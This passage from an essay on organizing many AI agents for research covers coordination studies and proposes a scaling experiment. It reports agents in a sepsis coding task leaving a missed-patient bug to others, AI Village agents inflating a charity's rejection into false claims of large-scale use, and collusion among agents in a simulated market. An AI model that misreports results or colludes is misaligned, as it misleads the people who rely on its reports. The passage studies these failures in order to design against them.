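Transcripts of the sepsis runs suggest that teams scored lower because their agents were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Many kept to their assigned part even after seeing a problem. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. Most of that drop came from whether an agent tried to fix the problem, which is so close to the final outcome that the drop overstates how much the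 behaviours explain. On the news task, the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat, peer review and telling every coder to take responsibility for safety. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the average sepsis score by 26 points. Adding a safety document written by the manager raised the gain to 32 points and gave the most reliable results across both tasks.

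This finding is more relevant to AI research than those of most social simulations, because the agents had assigned roles and wrote and tested software. A research team could similarly have one agent prepare data, another run experiments and a third write the paper, with nobody checking whether the conclusion follows. But the study used only Claude models, and the team on the software tasks stayed at nine agents, so there is no evidence that the problem grows with the population.

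### A warning about scale or a lack of design

People who see failed societies as a warning can also point to groups that had a common goal. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, where 27 agents from several developers work on shared projects for eight hours a day. In one project, the agents built a tool that helps people find out which benefits they can claim. They offered it to charities, and Heifer International replied with a polite, probably automated rejection.

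The agents recorded this reply as proof that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organizations that Heifer's teams were using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. The error persisted because the agents relied on one another's records instead of checking the original email. Kozobarich argues that better models may improve the work of individual agents without improving the organizations they work in.

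Much research is more like this project than like checking a proof. Agents have to decide which questions matter, when a result is complete and whether an experiment supports a broader claim. Checking can also take a lot of human time. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time they saved checking its output. If a larger population of agents produces claims faster than anyone can check them, the extra claims may be of little use.

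The opposing argument is that a designed organization can remove the conditions behind these failures. Moltbook's agents had no common task, and the AI Village had no program that rejected false claims about Heifer. The Navier–Stokes run had both a common task and a proof checker, and succeeded with about 10,000 agents. Chan and colleagues point out that AI research is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success, so it may be easier to organize this way than most other work.

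Enforcing rules can work better than asking agents to behave well. Asaria and colleagues cite a simulated market in which enforced rules reduced severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while written instructions against collusion made no reliable difference. Designers of a research collective could likewise keep some groups separate, reserve compute for replication and give one agent authority over the final result.

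The case for design is stronger when a task has a reliable test that is easy to run. But a test can only check the ideas agents come up with, so a large population could still waste most of its effort if many agents pursue the same ones. For work without a clear test, the warning that adding agents makes things worse is harder to dismiss, though the AI Village can't show this because it is an uncontrolled project with 27 agents.

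### An experiment with one model and one budget

A controlled experiment could address much of this disagreement. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large populations a well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently. Asaria and colleagues propose comparing different forms of organization with the same amount of compute. The two ideas could be combined by testing 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of one model under three conditions:

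- **Isolated:** agents work alone, and the researchers keep the best result.
- **Planned:** a lead agent assigns the work and combines the results.
- **Self-organized:** agents can exchange messages and results, and decide among themselves what to do.

Every run would have the same total budget for model calls and experiments, so agents in larger populations would each have less. Comparing population sizes would show whether it is better to divide a budget among many agents or concentrate it in a few. The isolated runs would be the baseline for measuring what contact and planning add.

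Estimating the exponent used in forecasts would require another set of runs in which each agent gets the same number of model calls, so that total labour grows with the population, while compute for experiments stays fixed. The resulting exponent would reflect both losses from poor coordination and the shortage of experiments, as Forethought's 0.3 does.

The best measure would be how long each population takes to reach the same improvement. Comparing improvements after a fixed time would underrate the more successful populations, because later gains are harder to find. If 100 agents take ten days to reach a target and 1,000 take four, the larger population's rate of progress is 2.5 times as high, which means the rate grows as population size raised to an exponent of about 0.4. Measuring the exponent separately for each tenfold increase in population would show whether it falls as the population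 grows, as Trammell expects.

Agents' progress on NanoGPT can also be compared with people's. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement in a public contest to train NanoGPT faster costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Agents would have to start from a version newer than their training data and work without internet access, since they could otherwise copy published improvements.

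Adding a second task that has no automatic score would test whether the results apply to research that is harder to check. Agents could investigate an open question, and experts could judge the reports without knowing which condition produced them. The researchers could also count distinct ideas, failed replications and cases where an agent noticed a problem but left it to others. If planned groups did well on NanoGPT but no better than isolated agents on the open question, that would suggest the benefits of planning depend on having a clear test.

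Running the experiment five times per condition with 1,000 agents would cost about $10 million in model calls, at the roughly $650 per agent estimated for the Navier–Stokes run. With 10,000 agents, it would cost about $100 million.
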